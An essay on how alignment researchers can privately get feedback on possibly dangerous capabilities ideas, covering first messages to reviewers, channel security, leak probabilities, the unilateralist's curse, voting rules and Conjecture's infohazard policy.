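OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

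Scientific American reported a separate denial from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who said the model had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, with a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The full Navier–Stokes solution did use a method similar to theirs. That is weak evidence of copying, because the pair were extending an approach that two other mathematicians had developed over several years. However, Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else pursuing that approach.

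The public evidence doesn't establish that the prompts had any influence. Still, other authors should give OpenAI's first statement more weight than its second. In the first, OpenAI acknowledges that use of a product might help improve a model, which is a reason for concern, while the reassurance in the second covers only one user's prompts to one tool over two months. Before typing in the part that makes an idea work, an author should check what the provider may do with conversations, or use a model that runs on their own computer.

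Both sides agree that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI by word of mouth. OpenAI wrote that it began its effort on 1 September, encouraged by rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems and by the strength of its new internal model. The rumours were exaggerated, since the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. Even so, OpenAI's agents had a Navier–Stokes solution by 5 September. Buckmaster had heard one version of the rumour from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else.

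### The first message

The Navier–Stokes rumour apparently contained no method, but a company still put thousands of AI agents on the problem, partly because of it. Conjecture's internal policy addresses this kind of leak. It treats even Conjecture's interest in using a published technique to train networks faster as a presumptive infohazard, because news of that interest could draw attention to the technique. An author therefore has to be careful when writing to a potential reviewer, even if the message leaves out the details.

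The first message should describe the kind of idea and the reason for concern, but withhold the mechanism (the specific thing that makes the idea work) until the reviewer has agreed to terms. Biosecurity already has a similar practice. A staff member who provided a contact form offered to arrange a phone call or another more secure channel if sensitive details were needed.

Here is an invented example, from an author who has found a way to train small models on less data:

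> Dear Dr Marsh,
>
> I work on interpretability, mostly alone. While studying how small language models store facts, I found a change to training that seems to make them learn more efficiently. I've tested it on two small models. I spent two days searching for earlier work and found nothing close. I was going to post the whole project on LessWrong, but I'm not sure whether to include this part. Could you read one page and tell me whether the idea is already known and whether you would publish it? I think it would take about twenty minutes, and I won't post anything before the end of next month. I'd ask you not to pass the idea on or use it in your own work unless I publish it, though that wouldn't apply to anything you already know or later find independently. Could you also check with me before consulting anyone else? Nobody has seen it yet. If you agree, I can explain it on a call. If you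 don't have time, is there someone else you would ask?

The message mentions training efficiency because Dr Marsh needs to know whether the question is in her field. It leaves out what the author changed and how large the improvement was. A striking number might help get a reply, but anyone who saw the email would also learn from it that the problem was worth working on.

The two days of searching and the small tests show that the author did some work before asking for help. They also let the reviewer see quickly what is missing. If Dr Marsh knows that effects of this kind usually vanish in larger models, she can say so without learning the method.

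The terms exempt things the reviewer already knows because she has to agree before seeing the idea. Without this exception, a researcher in the same area might find that she had promised to abandon her own project. Some people will be unable to accept even these terms, for example because their employer expects them to report what they learn. It is much better for the author to find this out before sending the page.

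The last question makes it easy for her to decline and still help. Asking her to check before consulting anyone else keeps her from revealing the idea to another person when she suggests them as a reviewer.

### Choosing a channel

Almost any private channel will do for a message like that. The choice of channel matters more when sending the mechanism, because channels differ in who has access and what records remain.

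| Channel | Who else might read it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong private message | Staff with database access, or someone who breaks into the site | The message, since the site rarely deletes data |
| LessWrong shared draft | The same people, and anyone who obtains an active sharing link | The draft and its earlier revisions |
| Unlisted post | Anyone who obtains the address, and whoever runs the host | The page and any copies of it |
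| Google document | Anyone whom the sharing settings let in, and the provider | Earlier versions, which editors can open |
| End-to-end encrypted message | Anyone with access to either person's device | The message on both devices until they delete it |
| Conversation | Anyone close enough to hear | Memories and notes |

LessWrong introduced shared drafts in July 2018. At first, reviewers got no notification and could find a draft only by editing the URL of a profile page. They could comment on early shared drafts, but the site later removed this feature, partly because it wasn't clear whether the comments should stay on the post after publication. It then added Google Docs-style comments and suggested edits. Authors could share a draft with named users, who received a notification, or send other people the link.

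A shared draft now has a setting for what "anyone with the link" can do, so people the author hasn't named may also have access. LessWrong tells authors who want help from an AI agent to give anyone with the link permission to edit, then copy the draft's address, which contains a secret key. Anyone who gets that address can read and change the draft. An author who wants only two reviewers to see a draft should leave this setting off, or move the sensitive part elsewhere before asking an agent to proofread the rest.

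Everyone on the site's core team can also, in principle, query the database, and one team member said there was no tamper-proof log of who had looked at what. The same person said staff don't read private messages without permission unless someone complains of spam or harassment, and don't read drafts that the author has never published. In a separate discussion, however, a moderator said the team had sometimes skimmed a new user's other drafts when the user's first post looked like the work of a crank and they were considering a ban. Newcomers with an ambitious theory about AI are especially likely to give that impression. The moderator thought new automatic limits on posting might have made the practice unnecessary.

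In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (April 2026), the site administrator RobertM asked users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or messages. A breach could expose both, along with deleted comments, earlier revisions of published posts and conversations with the site's AI chat features. Removing a dangerous paragraph before publication therefore doesn't remove it from LessWrong's records. RobertM said that permanently deleting user data would take many months of engineering, although staff might make an exception for a long-standing user with a compelling case.

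The administrator didn't consider the site a valuable target and expected thieves to search stolen data for passwords and access keys. The team had no immediate plans to change anything, the administrator said. A commenter found this too complacent, because AI was making attacks easier and a leak can't be undone, and proposed deleting old private messages. A team member disagreed and put the chance of someone publishing users' private messages below 5%. In an earlier incident, an attacker had used one of the site's old access keys for a large amount of AI usage. Staff had no specific reason to think the attacker had read user data, but most ways of finding that key would also have exposed the database credentials.

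An unlisted post is simpler and has fewer controls. The author publishes a page that doesn't appear in any index and sends reviewers the address. If a reviewer forwards the address, the new reader can open the page without the author knowing.

Many authors prefer Google Docs for their comments. A contributor to *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* liked having each comment attached to a particular passage, and being able to discuss a suggested change right where it would go. But if an author writes out the whole mechanism, deletes it, and then shares the document for a first opinion, a reviewer with editing rights may find the deleted text in the version history. Reviewers who can only view or comment can't see that history, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*. Guiding Tech's *How to View and Manage Version History in Google Docs* notes that users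 can't delete individual versions, and recommends making a new copy and deleting the original. The author should do this before sharing anything and send only the copy.

Encrypted messages avoid most of these problems. A developer on the EA Forum recommended Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for very private communication. The EA Forum's messages weren't end-to-end encrypted, and by default the site emailed a copy to the recipient. Encryption protects a message in transit, but a reviewer can still take a screenshot of it.

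Conjecture told its staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible and keep it out of documents. A conversation leaves less to steal, and the author can stop as soon as the reviewer recognises the idea. But equations and tables of results are hard to convey aloud, and the reviewer may misremember what was said. A sensible approach is to explain the idea on a call and send a short encrypted note only if the reviewer needs one.

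These precautions would not stop a determined government, but most authors only need to guard against forwarding, carelessness and ordinary break-ins. When forum users discussed a shared private system for such ideas, one commenter recommended writing only on paper and talking only in rooms without microphones, but doubted that governments cared much about what LessWrong users wrote. Another suggested disguising the key words, but someone replied that language models would easily decode them.

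### How many people to ask

Each extra reviewer may catch something the others missed, but may also leak the idea. Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it didn't share its secrets with the whole company. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and people's chances of leaking it are independent, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture gave the results for thirty people, though an author is more likely to ask three reviewers.

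| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 1 person | 3 people | 6 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The column for six people shows what happens if three reviewers each consult one colleague. If each person has a 0.95 chance of keeping the secret, the chance that everyone keeps it falls from 0.86 to 0.74, and the author may not know that six people are involved. Conjecture addressed this by keeping a written list of everyone who knew each secret and letting people on the list object before anyone joined it. An author can do the same on a small scale by recording each reviewer's name and asking to approve anyone a reviewer wants to add.

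The table also shows that choosing reviewers carefully can matter more than keeping the group small. Six people at 0.99 are safer than two at 0.95, who have a 0.90 probability of both keeping the secret. But these probabilities are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers leak what colleagues tell them in confidence, and an author can't tell whether a particular friend's probability is 0.99 or 0.90.

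The independence assumption is also doubtful. If three reviewers are perfectly discreet and the only risk is a 5% chance that someone breaks into their shared document, the probability that the idea stays secret is 0.95, not the 0.86 that independence implies. But a reviewer who knows that two others have seen the idea may mention it to a fourth person, assuming that it is no longer much of a secret. If this happens, each person's chance of keeping the secret falls as the group grows, and the table is too optimistic.

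The length of time matters too, since, as Conjecture noted, it is easier to keep a secret for one month than for ten years. If each of three reviewers has a 99% chance of keeping the idea private in any given month, the chance that all three do so is about 97% for one month but only about 70% for a year. This assumes the monthly risk stays constant, though it may fall as people forget the idea or lose interest in it. Still, asking reviewers to stay quiet for the few weeks the author spends deciding is a much smaller request than asking them to stay quiet indefinitely.

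A leak may do no harm, since the idea may go to somebody who ignores it. The author has to judge whether another opinion is worth the added risk. If each reviewer has a 0.95 chance of keeping the idea secret, adding a third lowers the chance that they all do from 0.90 to 0.86. It therefore makes sense to ask people one at a time, because if the first reviewer finds the idea in an old paper, the author needn't show it to the other two.

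### What a reviewer owes the author

Reviewers sometimes conclude that an idea is harmless and see no reason to keep it secret. For such cases, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposed that a person who hears about an exfohazard from another alignment researcher should not spread it, even if they think the researcher's worry is absurd.

Ruthenis starts from the fact that alignment researchers disagree deeply about how AI will become dangerous. One of their views may be roughly right, but nearly everyone else will find it unconvincing. If people feel free to repeat whatever their own views imply is harmless, they will eventually repeat something that is actually dangerous. Researchers could prevent this by confiding only in people who already agree with them, but then each group would lose the others' criticism.

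Taken literally, the rule would let anyone forbid discussion of anything. Ruthenis imagined a stranger in the street declaring that birds are an exfohazard and must never be mentioned. So the rule covers only people who know about an idea solely because they were told it in this way. People who already knew about it, or later discover it through their own research, may talk about it. This is meant to ensure that telling someone an exfohazard doesn't make them more likely to spread it.

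One critic asked what would happen if Alice described her research and an unrelated person, Bob, considered it hazardous. The critic thought having to obey Bob would be a terrible policy, especially since someone will consider almost any research hazardous. Leake replied that only the person who shared the idea could impose the restriction, and Ruthenis confirmed this. The critic accepted that version but thought ordinary manners already covered it, since people shouldn't repeat what they're told if the teller wouldn't want them to.

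Another commenter wanted the exception to be a matter of degree. If someone would have discovered the idea by themselves a week later, the person who told them should be able to bind them for only a week. This is fair in principle, but it relies on reviewers' guesses about when they would have discovered the idea, and they have a motive to guess that it would have been soon. The commenter also wasn't sure how well it would work in practice.

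Ruthenis acknowledged two further gaps. A reviewer might secretly use the idea to speed up their own AI research, or a half-remembered conversation might lead them to the same idea, which they would sincerely believe they had found independently. Both are most likely with the most knowledgeable reviewers, because they are the ones able to use or rediscover the idea. The invented message therefore includes a request that Dr Marsh not use the idea, as well as not pass it on, though no wording can prevent an honest mistake about where an idea came from.

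*My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues against small groups keeping such secrets at all, because only zero people, one person or everyone can stably know something. Its premises are the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and the claim that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. On this view, a secret shared by several people protects nobody and just gives them an advantage over everybody else. Someone who knows an infohazard and strongly suspects that another person knows it too is therefore obliged to publish it, after some kind of responsible disclosure to the local government.

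A commenter thought some of the post's reasoning didn't hold up. For instance, if two people can't keep a secret, it is hard to see how secretive communities could keep accumulating infohazards, as the post predicts. The commenter distinguished hazards that people can mitigate from those they can't, and favored responsible disclosure, partly because one person alone isn't smart enough to tell which kind they have found.

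The post itself concedes that a secret can be stable for a long time without being permanently stable, which is enough for private review. Three people don't have to keep an idea secret for life if the author will decide next month whether to post it. The second premise is also weak for capabilities insights. Publicizing a software flaw makes it less dangerous because people can fix it, but publicizing a faster way to train AI makes it available to every developer and leaves nothing to fix.

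The post still matters when choosing reviewers, because someone who holds this view could feel obliged to publish an idea as soon as the author shares it. According to the post, such people will hide their opinion if they want influence in a community that values secrecy. An author can't reliably identify them by reputation, so it is worth asking potential reviewers what they would do if they disagreed with the author about the danger.

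## Deciding when the answers differ

An author who consults several people may get different answers. Researchers who gave their opinions in 2023 on publishing interpretability work disagreed widely.

If one reviewer thinks the idea is new and another names a paper that contains it, the author can settle the disagreement by reading the paper. Disagreements are harder to resolve when the reviewers accept the same facts but still differ about posting. The author then needs a rule for combining their answers. The choice of rule matters because one that reliably stops harmful posts may also stop most harmless ones.

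### The unilateralist's curse

The usual argument against relying on one's own judgement comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of its imagined cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

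The scientist with the most favourable opinion decides the outcome, and the most favourable of several opinions is usually too favourable. This is true even if the scientists all want what is best for everyone, none of them is reckless, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

Suppose that five people each have the same harmful idea, and that each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, all five judge correctly with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If any one of them may publish, the idea therefore comes out with probability 0.41. If at least three of the five must approve, the probability is:

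10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The gap widens as more people have the idea:

| People who have the harmful idea | It comes out if any one may publish | It comes out if a majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.00003 |

Bostrom and colleagues used a more detailed model, in which the chance of a wrong judgement depends on how harmful the idea is. Each person's estimate of the idea's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of one unit and there are five people, an idea with a true value of −0.5 gets posted about 84% of the time. This falls to 58% at −1 and 11% at −2. The curse is therefore strongest for mildly harmful ideas, because people usually recognise very harmful ones.

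That is less reassuring for ideas whose effects are hard to judge. If the typical error doubles, an idea with a value of −2 gets posted as often as an idea with a value of −1 did before. Armstrong made a similar point about small chances of extreme harm in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). People have little data on such risks, so they rely on their own theories and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

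Bostrom and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the position of an author with a capabilities insight. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may have made the same decision. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. One person's estimate had been enough to end the silence, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The paper leaves open whether he was wrong to speak.

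The model doesn't apply to a forum author who is the only person with the idea, because there is no group for the most optimistic person to decide for. Reviewers can still correct the author's mistake, but asking them gives the idea to more people who could publish it. If four reviewers each feel free to post it, the most optimistic person can decide for the whole group, which the review was supposed to prevent. Reviewers should therefore agree beforehand to leave the decision to the author or to whatever vote the author arranges.

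An author can also recreate the unilateralist's curse by asking reviewers one at a time until one approves. If each reviewer independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving a harmful idea, an author willing to ask up to five will get approval with probability 0.41, the same as if five people could each publish alone.

### Why asking works better than modesty

Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, lower their own estimates to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic, or let the group decide even if they still disagree with it. The paper's slogan for the third is "comply in action, defy in thought".

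Sharing evidence is difficult when the evidence itself is hazardous. The paper acknowledges that disclosing information may be the very action in dispute, and that people often disagree about a project even after everyone knows the relevant facts. An author therefore has to limit who sees the idea, because it could leak, and cannot expect the discussion to end in agreement.

Authors can lower their own estimate of a post's value without disclosing the idea to anyone. In the paper's model, good and bad ideas are equally common, and most are only mildly good or bad. If only one person could act, they should go ahead with any idea that looks better than not acting. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 0.54 units, and if four could, only if it is at least 1. An author who knows that several others have the same idea should therefore post only if posting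 looks clearly beneficial.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post on the game theory of the problem, explains that an author's decision whether to publish matters only if everyone else stays silent, since the idea gets out if anyone else publishes. The author should therefore consider what the others' silence would mean.

Suppose that harmful and beneficial ideas are equally common, and that each of five people judges an idea correctly with probability 0.9 and publishes it if it looks beneficial. If the author thinks an idea is beneficial but the other four have stayed silent, then four people have judged it harmful. One of those judgements cancels the author's, and each of the other three multiplies the odds of harm by nine, so the odds that the idea is harmful are 9³, or 729 to 1.

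But if everybody reasons like this, nobody publishes anything, and nobody can tell from silence what the others think. The post proposes that people who judge an idea beneficial publish it only some of the time. If there are fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful idea is as bad as withholding a beneficial one, each should publish about 15% of the ideas that look good to them. By the post's formulas, a harmful idea would then be published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own judgement. If the same fifteen people decided by majority vote, it would be published about 2% of the time.

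Modesty is therefore much less effective than a vote. It is also hard to apply on a forum, where most people who haven't posted an idea have never had it. An author who can't safely consult anyone could instead follow the paper's suggestion to imagine a vote among the people able to publish and post only if a majority would probably approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but even an inaccurate guess can restrain those who know they are unusually optimistic.

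### The opposite error

A group can also be too cautious if any one member can stop a project, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

An author who posts only if every reviewer approves gives each of them a veto. Suppose five reviewers look at a harmless idea and each independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly objecting. All five approve with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so a unanimity rule blocks the idea with probability 0.67. A majority rule blocks it only if at least three object, which has a probability of 0.06.

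The two kinds of mistake can be compared for every possible rule, still assuming that each reviewer wrongly approves a harmful idea with probability 0.1:

| Approvals needed from five reviewers | A harmful idea comes out | The rule blocks a harmless idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.67 |

How many approvals to require depends on how common harmful ideas are and how much worse it is to publish one than to lose a harmless post. Requiring four approvals instead of three stops another 0.81% of harmful ideas but blocks another 20.5% of harmless ones. If one in ten ideas sent for review is harmful, harmless ideas are nine times as common, so the change is worthwhile only if publishing a harmful idea is at least 9 × 20.5 / 0.81, or about 230, times as bad as losing a harmless post. By the same calculation,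 requiring three approvals instead of two is worthwhile above a ratio of about 6, and requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile above about 8,000.

An author who thinks publishing a harmful post would be 50 times as bad as losing a harmless one should therefore use a simple majority. Unanimity makes sense only for someone who thinks the worst ideas could do enormous damage. Some people in this debate think so, but they should require unanimity only for ideas that could plausibly be among the worst. If they require it for everything, they will lose two thirds of their harmless posts.

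Another reason to worry about too much caution is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, many advances came from people who acted against the opinion of their time. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the paper's conclusion, discusses this concession.

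The paper replies that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. Even if acting alone has been good on balance, this may only be because scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, and the curse happened to offset that. Modern scientists win prizes for originality and for being first, so there may now be much less deference to offset.

Unlike Ellsberg, an author can also choose reviewers who have no reason to suppress the work. Ellsberg's colleagues held security clearances from the government whose failures the Pentagon Papers exposed.

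Armstrong thought many fields can tolerate individual mistakes because they have later checks. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for testing despite a hint of side effects, because later stages exist largely to find dangers. He thought the unilateralist's curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belonged in all three groups. A forum post has few later checks. Once it is public, readers may test whether its idea works, but nobody tests whether it was safe to publish.

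### When reviewers think alike

The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. This is doubtful in a small field where people read the same forums, learn from the same senior researchers and often work in the same few organisations. If they all wrongly believe that a certain kind of idea never works in large models, five approvals give little more assurance than one.

A simple way to show the effect is to suppose that all five reviewers make the same judgement in some share of cases, as if four had copied the fifth, and judge independently in the rest. Each reviewer's chance of making a mistake stays the same.

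| Share of cases in which all five judge alike | Harmful idea comes out, any one may publish | Harmful idea comes out, majority rule | Harmless idea blocked, unanimity rule | Harmless idea blocked, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.009 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| A quarter | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A single reviewer would let the harmful idea through with probability 0.1. Five independent reviewers voting by majority reduce that probability by 91%, but if they judge alike in half of all cases, the reduction is only 46%. Even if they judge alike in just one case out of ten, the chance of a harmful release is roughly double what it would be with independent reviewers, 0.018 instead of 0.009.

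Copying also weakens the curse, since people who think alike are less likely to include one unusual optimist. But it leaves the group no better than one person at noticing a shared mistake. Nobody appears to have measured how closely alignment researchers' judgements agree on particular ideas, so an author can't tell which row of the table applies.

Both sides of the theoretical argument depend on this assumption of independence. Bostrom and colleagues say that majority voting reduces the group's bias if individual biases are at least partly independent. A commenter on *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* warned that its analysis fails if people's errors are not independent.

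Armstrong gave the example of researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by people with very similar priorities, and general arguments about the value of knowledge. Armstrong thought these methods suited ordinary research problems, but saw no reason to expect them to work when there is a small chance of disaster. An interpretability researcher who asks four other interpretability researchers whether to publish has a similar problem, because all of them benefit if the field's customs allow publication.

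A vote may be skewed even if everyone votes honestly. Bostrom and colleagues noted that some people who think an action is harmful never learn how to do it, so a vote among those who can do it leaves them out. In AI, the people who best understand a new training method are often those who chose careers making training more efficient. People who considered such work too dangerous went into something else, and may be less able to judge the method. An author should therefore ask at least one knowledgeable person known to be cautious, and shouldn't count the vote of anyone who intends to publish regardless of the result.

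The author can keep reviewers' answers somewhat independent by not telling them what the others thought. The author can still ask people one at a time to limit leaks, as long as the second reviewer doesn't hear that the first, perhaps more famous, reviewer saw no problem. After everyone has answered, the author can share the reasons without names and ask if anyone wants to change their answer. Changes prompted by a new fact improve the vote, but a reviewer who switches after learning that they are in the minority only makes it look more decisive.

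It also helps to compare the reviewers' reasons before counting their votes. If three reviewers approve because they all remember the same failed experiment, their approvals rest on one piece of evidence. If that experiment turns out to have tested a different idea from the one in the post, all three approvals lose their basis.

### Conjecture's rule

The clearest written rule for combining answers is in the policy that Conjecture published on 29 July 2022. It covers ideas, projects and whole collections of code, and gives each of them one of three levels:

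- Secret information goes only to people on a written list, who may include outsiders.
- Private information goes to one or more groups, for instance everyone at Conjecture and at another alignment organisation. Staff may not put it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or in a paper.
- Public information is open to everyone, though staff should still use discretion about how widely they advertise it.

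Conjecture's "appointed infohazard coordinator", a role held by its chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to all secret and private projects. The coordinator and the leader of each new project choose its secrecy level together. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret by default.

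Moving in the other direction is much harder. A secret project becomes private only if every member and the coordinator agree. A private project becomes public only if every member agrees and the members get "a strong majority of approval" from trusted people outside Conjecture. The policy named Yudkowsky, Christiano, and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples. All four had given feedback on the policy, but Conjecture was still contacting possible reviewers, and none of the four had yet confirmed.

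The rule requires every project member at the company to agree, and it also requires a vote by people outside the company. This makes sense if staff and outsiders make different mistakes. Staff know the project best but want credit for it, while outsiders have less reason to favour publication. However, the rule also gives every project member a veto.

Conjecture didn't define a strong majority. For a rough estimate under the earlier assumptions, suppose it means three of four outsiders, and that each member and each outsider wrongly objects to a harmless project with probability 0.2. If the project has three members, they all agree with probability 0.51, and at least three of the four outsiders approve with probability 0.82. The project therefore becomes public with probability 0.42, so the rule keeps more than half of harmless projects private. If members are keen to publish and wrongly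 object only 5% of the time, the rule still keeps about 30% private.

The policy also gives outside reviewers no test for deciding whether to approve an idea, though it does list five things that staff should presume hazardous, including a new technique for training networks faster. Two reviewers could vote differently on the same idea because one weighs its capabilities benefits against its alignment benefits and the other objects to any capabilities benefit.

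### Objections to the rule

The most detailed criticism in the comments on Conjecture's policy came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. The commenter called the policy fairly thoughtful but opposed decisions by consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast. They preferred to have one person own each decision, perhaps with a veto if enough members objected, so that several worried members could block a release but one could not.

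The commenter also expected outside reviews to take months when people planned for days. Lightcone worked on the assumption that every outside party would be too slow, so it tried not to depend on any. For Conjecture, the commenter suggested recruiting outside voters in advance and asking them to promise an answer within, say, a month. An independent author can likewise give reviewers a deadline in the first message.

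Another commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because everyone who knows it has to agree. If each member wrongly objects with probability 0.2, a group of three blocks a harmless release with probability 0.49, and a group of ten with probability 0.89. The commenter wanted a rule that became stricter more slowly than the group grew. Requiring a fixed fraction of the group to agree would do this better than requiring unanimity. Under a simple majority, a larger group with independent judgements would block fewer harmless releases than a smaller one.

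The coordinator could also cause delays. The Lightcone commenter imagined a project finishing two months late because the coordinator had been too busy to tell the team whom they could consult. The proposed remedy was a set of deadlines. The coordinator would answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, and requests to add someone to a secret project within two days. For a change of level, the coordinator would give an opinion within five working days, then either refuse or start the process within two weeks of the request.

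The commenter also worried that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know everything. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous June 2023 post about Conjecture, raised the related concern that if only the chief executive could see every project, other employees might be unable to judge the company's strategy or tell whether it was adding to the danger from AI. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice.

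They also wanted more technical detail about the new research plan, which Conjecture was partly withholding under its policy. They suggested that if the details really were hazardous, Conjecture could show them to a few trusted researchers. The policy requires outside approval only before a project becomes public, so a project that stays private might never get an outside opinion.

There seems to be no published account of how the approval rule worked. One commenter had asked for a follow-up after six months, but recognised that Conjecture might struggle to give one without leaking something. Four months after the policy appeared, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that it bound all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The retrospective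 acknowledges disappointing research and time wasted on polishing posts, but it describes no case in which outside reviewers approved or refused a release.

It is also unclear whether the four named people ever agreed to take part. Another version of the rules, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), has the same approval requirement but names nobody, and refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" that it doesn't include. Conjecture may have left out the list because nobody had confirmed, or because it preferred not to publish the names. The policy therefore shows how one organisation planned to decide, but not whether the plan prevented harm or caused the delays that critics expected.

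Before contacting any reviewers, an author can write down how many approvals are needed to post. For example, the author might plan to ask four people and post if at least three approve. It would then be obvious if the author later added a fifth reviewer to get a different result.

The rule also has to cover reviewers who don't reply. It is better to replace them after the deadline than to count their silence as a vote, provided the author does this regardless of how the others have voted. If silence counts as approval, an idea can pass because everyone was busy, and if it counts as an objection, one busy reviewer can block the post.

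### Choosing what to do

An independent author can ignore reviewers' advice. This happened in an EA Forum discussion of a different kind of infohazard. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argued for talking openly about the risk that a superintelligent AI might threaten people with extreme suffering. A commenter recommended that anyone who doubts a hazard first discuss it privately with people who are more worried. An author who still disagrees should then find out how widely opinions vary and consider the unilateralist's curse. The commenter suggested taking the post down if its author had not done this. The author replied that they had already talked privately with a number of people and had heard no argument that changed their mind.

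The reply covers only the first part of the advice. An author who waits for a convincing argument is still relying on their own judgement, and the curse arises because the most optimistic person is sincerely unconvinced. The author should also ask how many of the people consulted would have published. If most of them wouldn't, that is a reason to hold back even if the author finds none of their arguments persuasive.

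The author can post the idea in full, post it without the key detail, share it with a limited group, wait, or drop it. The first three options reveal something the author can't take back, but an author who waits or drops the idea can still publish it later. Reviewers who disagree about publishing the whole idea may agree on a more limited option, so a split is easier to resolve than it would be if they could only vote for or against posting.

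If the agreed majority approves, the author can post the idea in full, but should first reply to any objection from the minority, especially one that contains a fact the other reviewers didn't know. One reviewer who has seen the method work in a large model should count for more than three who only doubt that it would.

The second option is to post without the key detail. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a LessWrong post, mentions a team that evaluated GPT-4 and Claude. The team published a description of its tests but left out the transcripts and the details of the AI agents it had built. Similarly, the writer of the invented letter to Dr Marsh could publish the findings on how models store facts and leave out the change to training.

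This works only if readers can't easily work out what is missing. If the author mentions removing a dangerous training trick, readers will know that it exists and roughly where to look. The author could give the shortened version to a reviewer who hasn't seen the original and ask them to guess the missing part. If the reviewer succeeds in an afternoon, removing the detail has achieved very little. Readers also can't check the result properly without the detail, so this option is worth less when the alignment benefit depends on other people repeating the experiment.

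If only a few alignment researchers would use an idea, its author can instead share it with a limited group. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a LessWrong post from September 2022, describes informal networks that already did this to some degree, for example by passing around Google Docs. Its writer knew of no infrastructure for this kind of sharing and thought the networks were hard to expand safely. People outside the networks, including most newcomers, would not receive the work. Each new member also makes a leak more likely, so the author should decide who needs the idea before sending it to anyone.

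Waiting for others to publish makes sense when the reviewers expect someone else to find the idea soon, or when they disagree because of uncertainty that time may resolve. The author should set a date for another literature search, since an open-ended wait easily becomes permanent. If someone else does publish the idea, the author can post whatever adds to it for alignment. But the other person then gets the credit, and alignment researchers do without the idea in the meantime. As Rotblat's case shows, an author who is waiting may also release the idea in response to alarming news that later turns out to be wrong, so it is worth consulting the same reviewers again before changing the decision.

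Finally, the author can drop the idea. This is easiest when the idea has little value for alignment, since almost nothing is lost even if it was harmless. But someone else may still publish it. In the earlier example of five people who share a harmful idea, if one drops it, there is still a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of the other four releases it. That is much better than certain release, but the person who holds back isn't solely responsible for what happens next.

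Dropping an idea leaves the author with a secret to keep, which can be hard. Conjecture warned that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to reveal a secret, and thought that long-running and frightening projects added to the risk. An author who has shown the idea to reviewers can at least talk to them about it. The reviewers also need to know the decision, because the author is now asking them to stay quiet for good.

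## What reviewers advised

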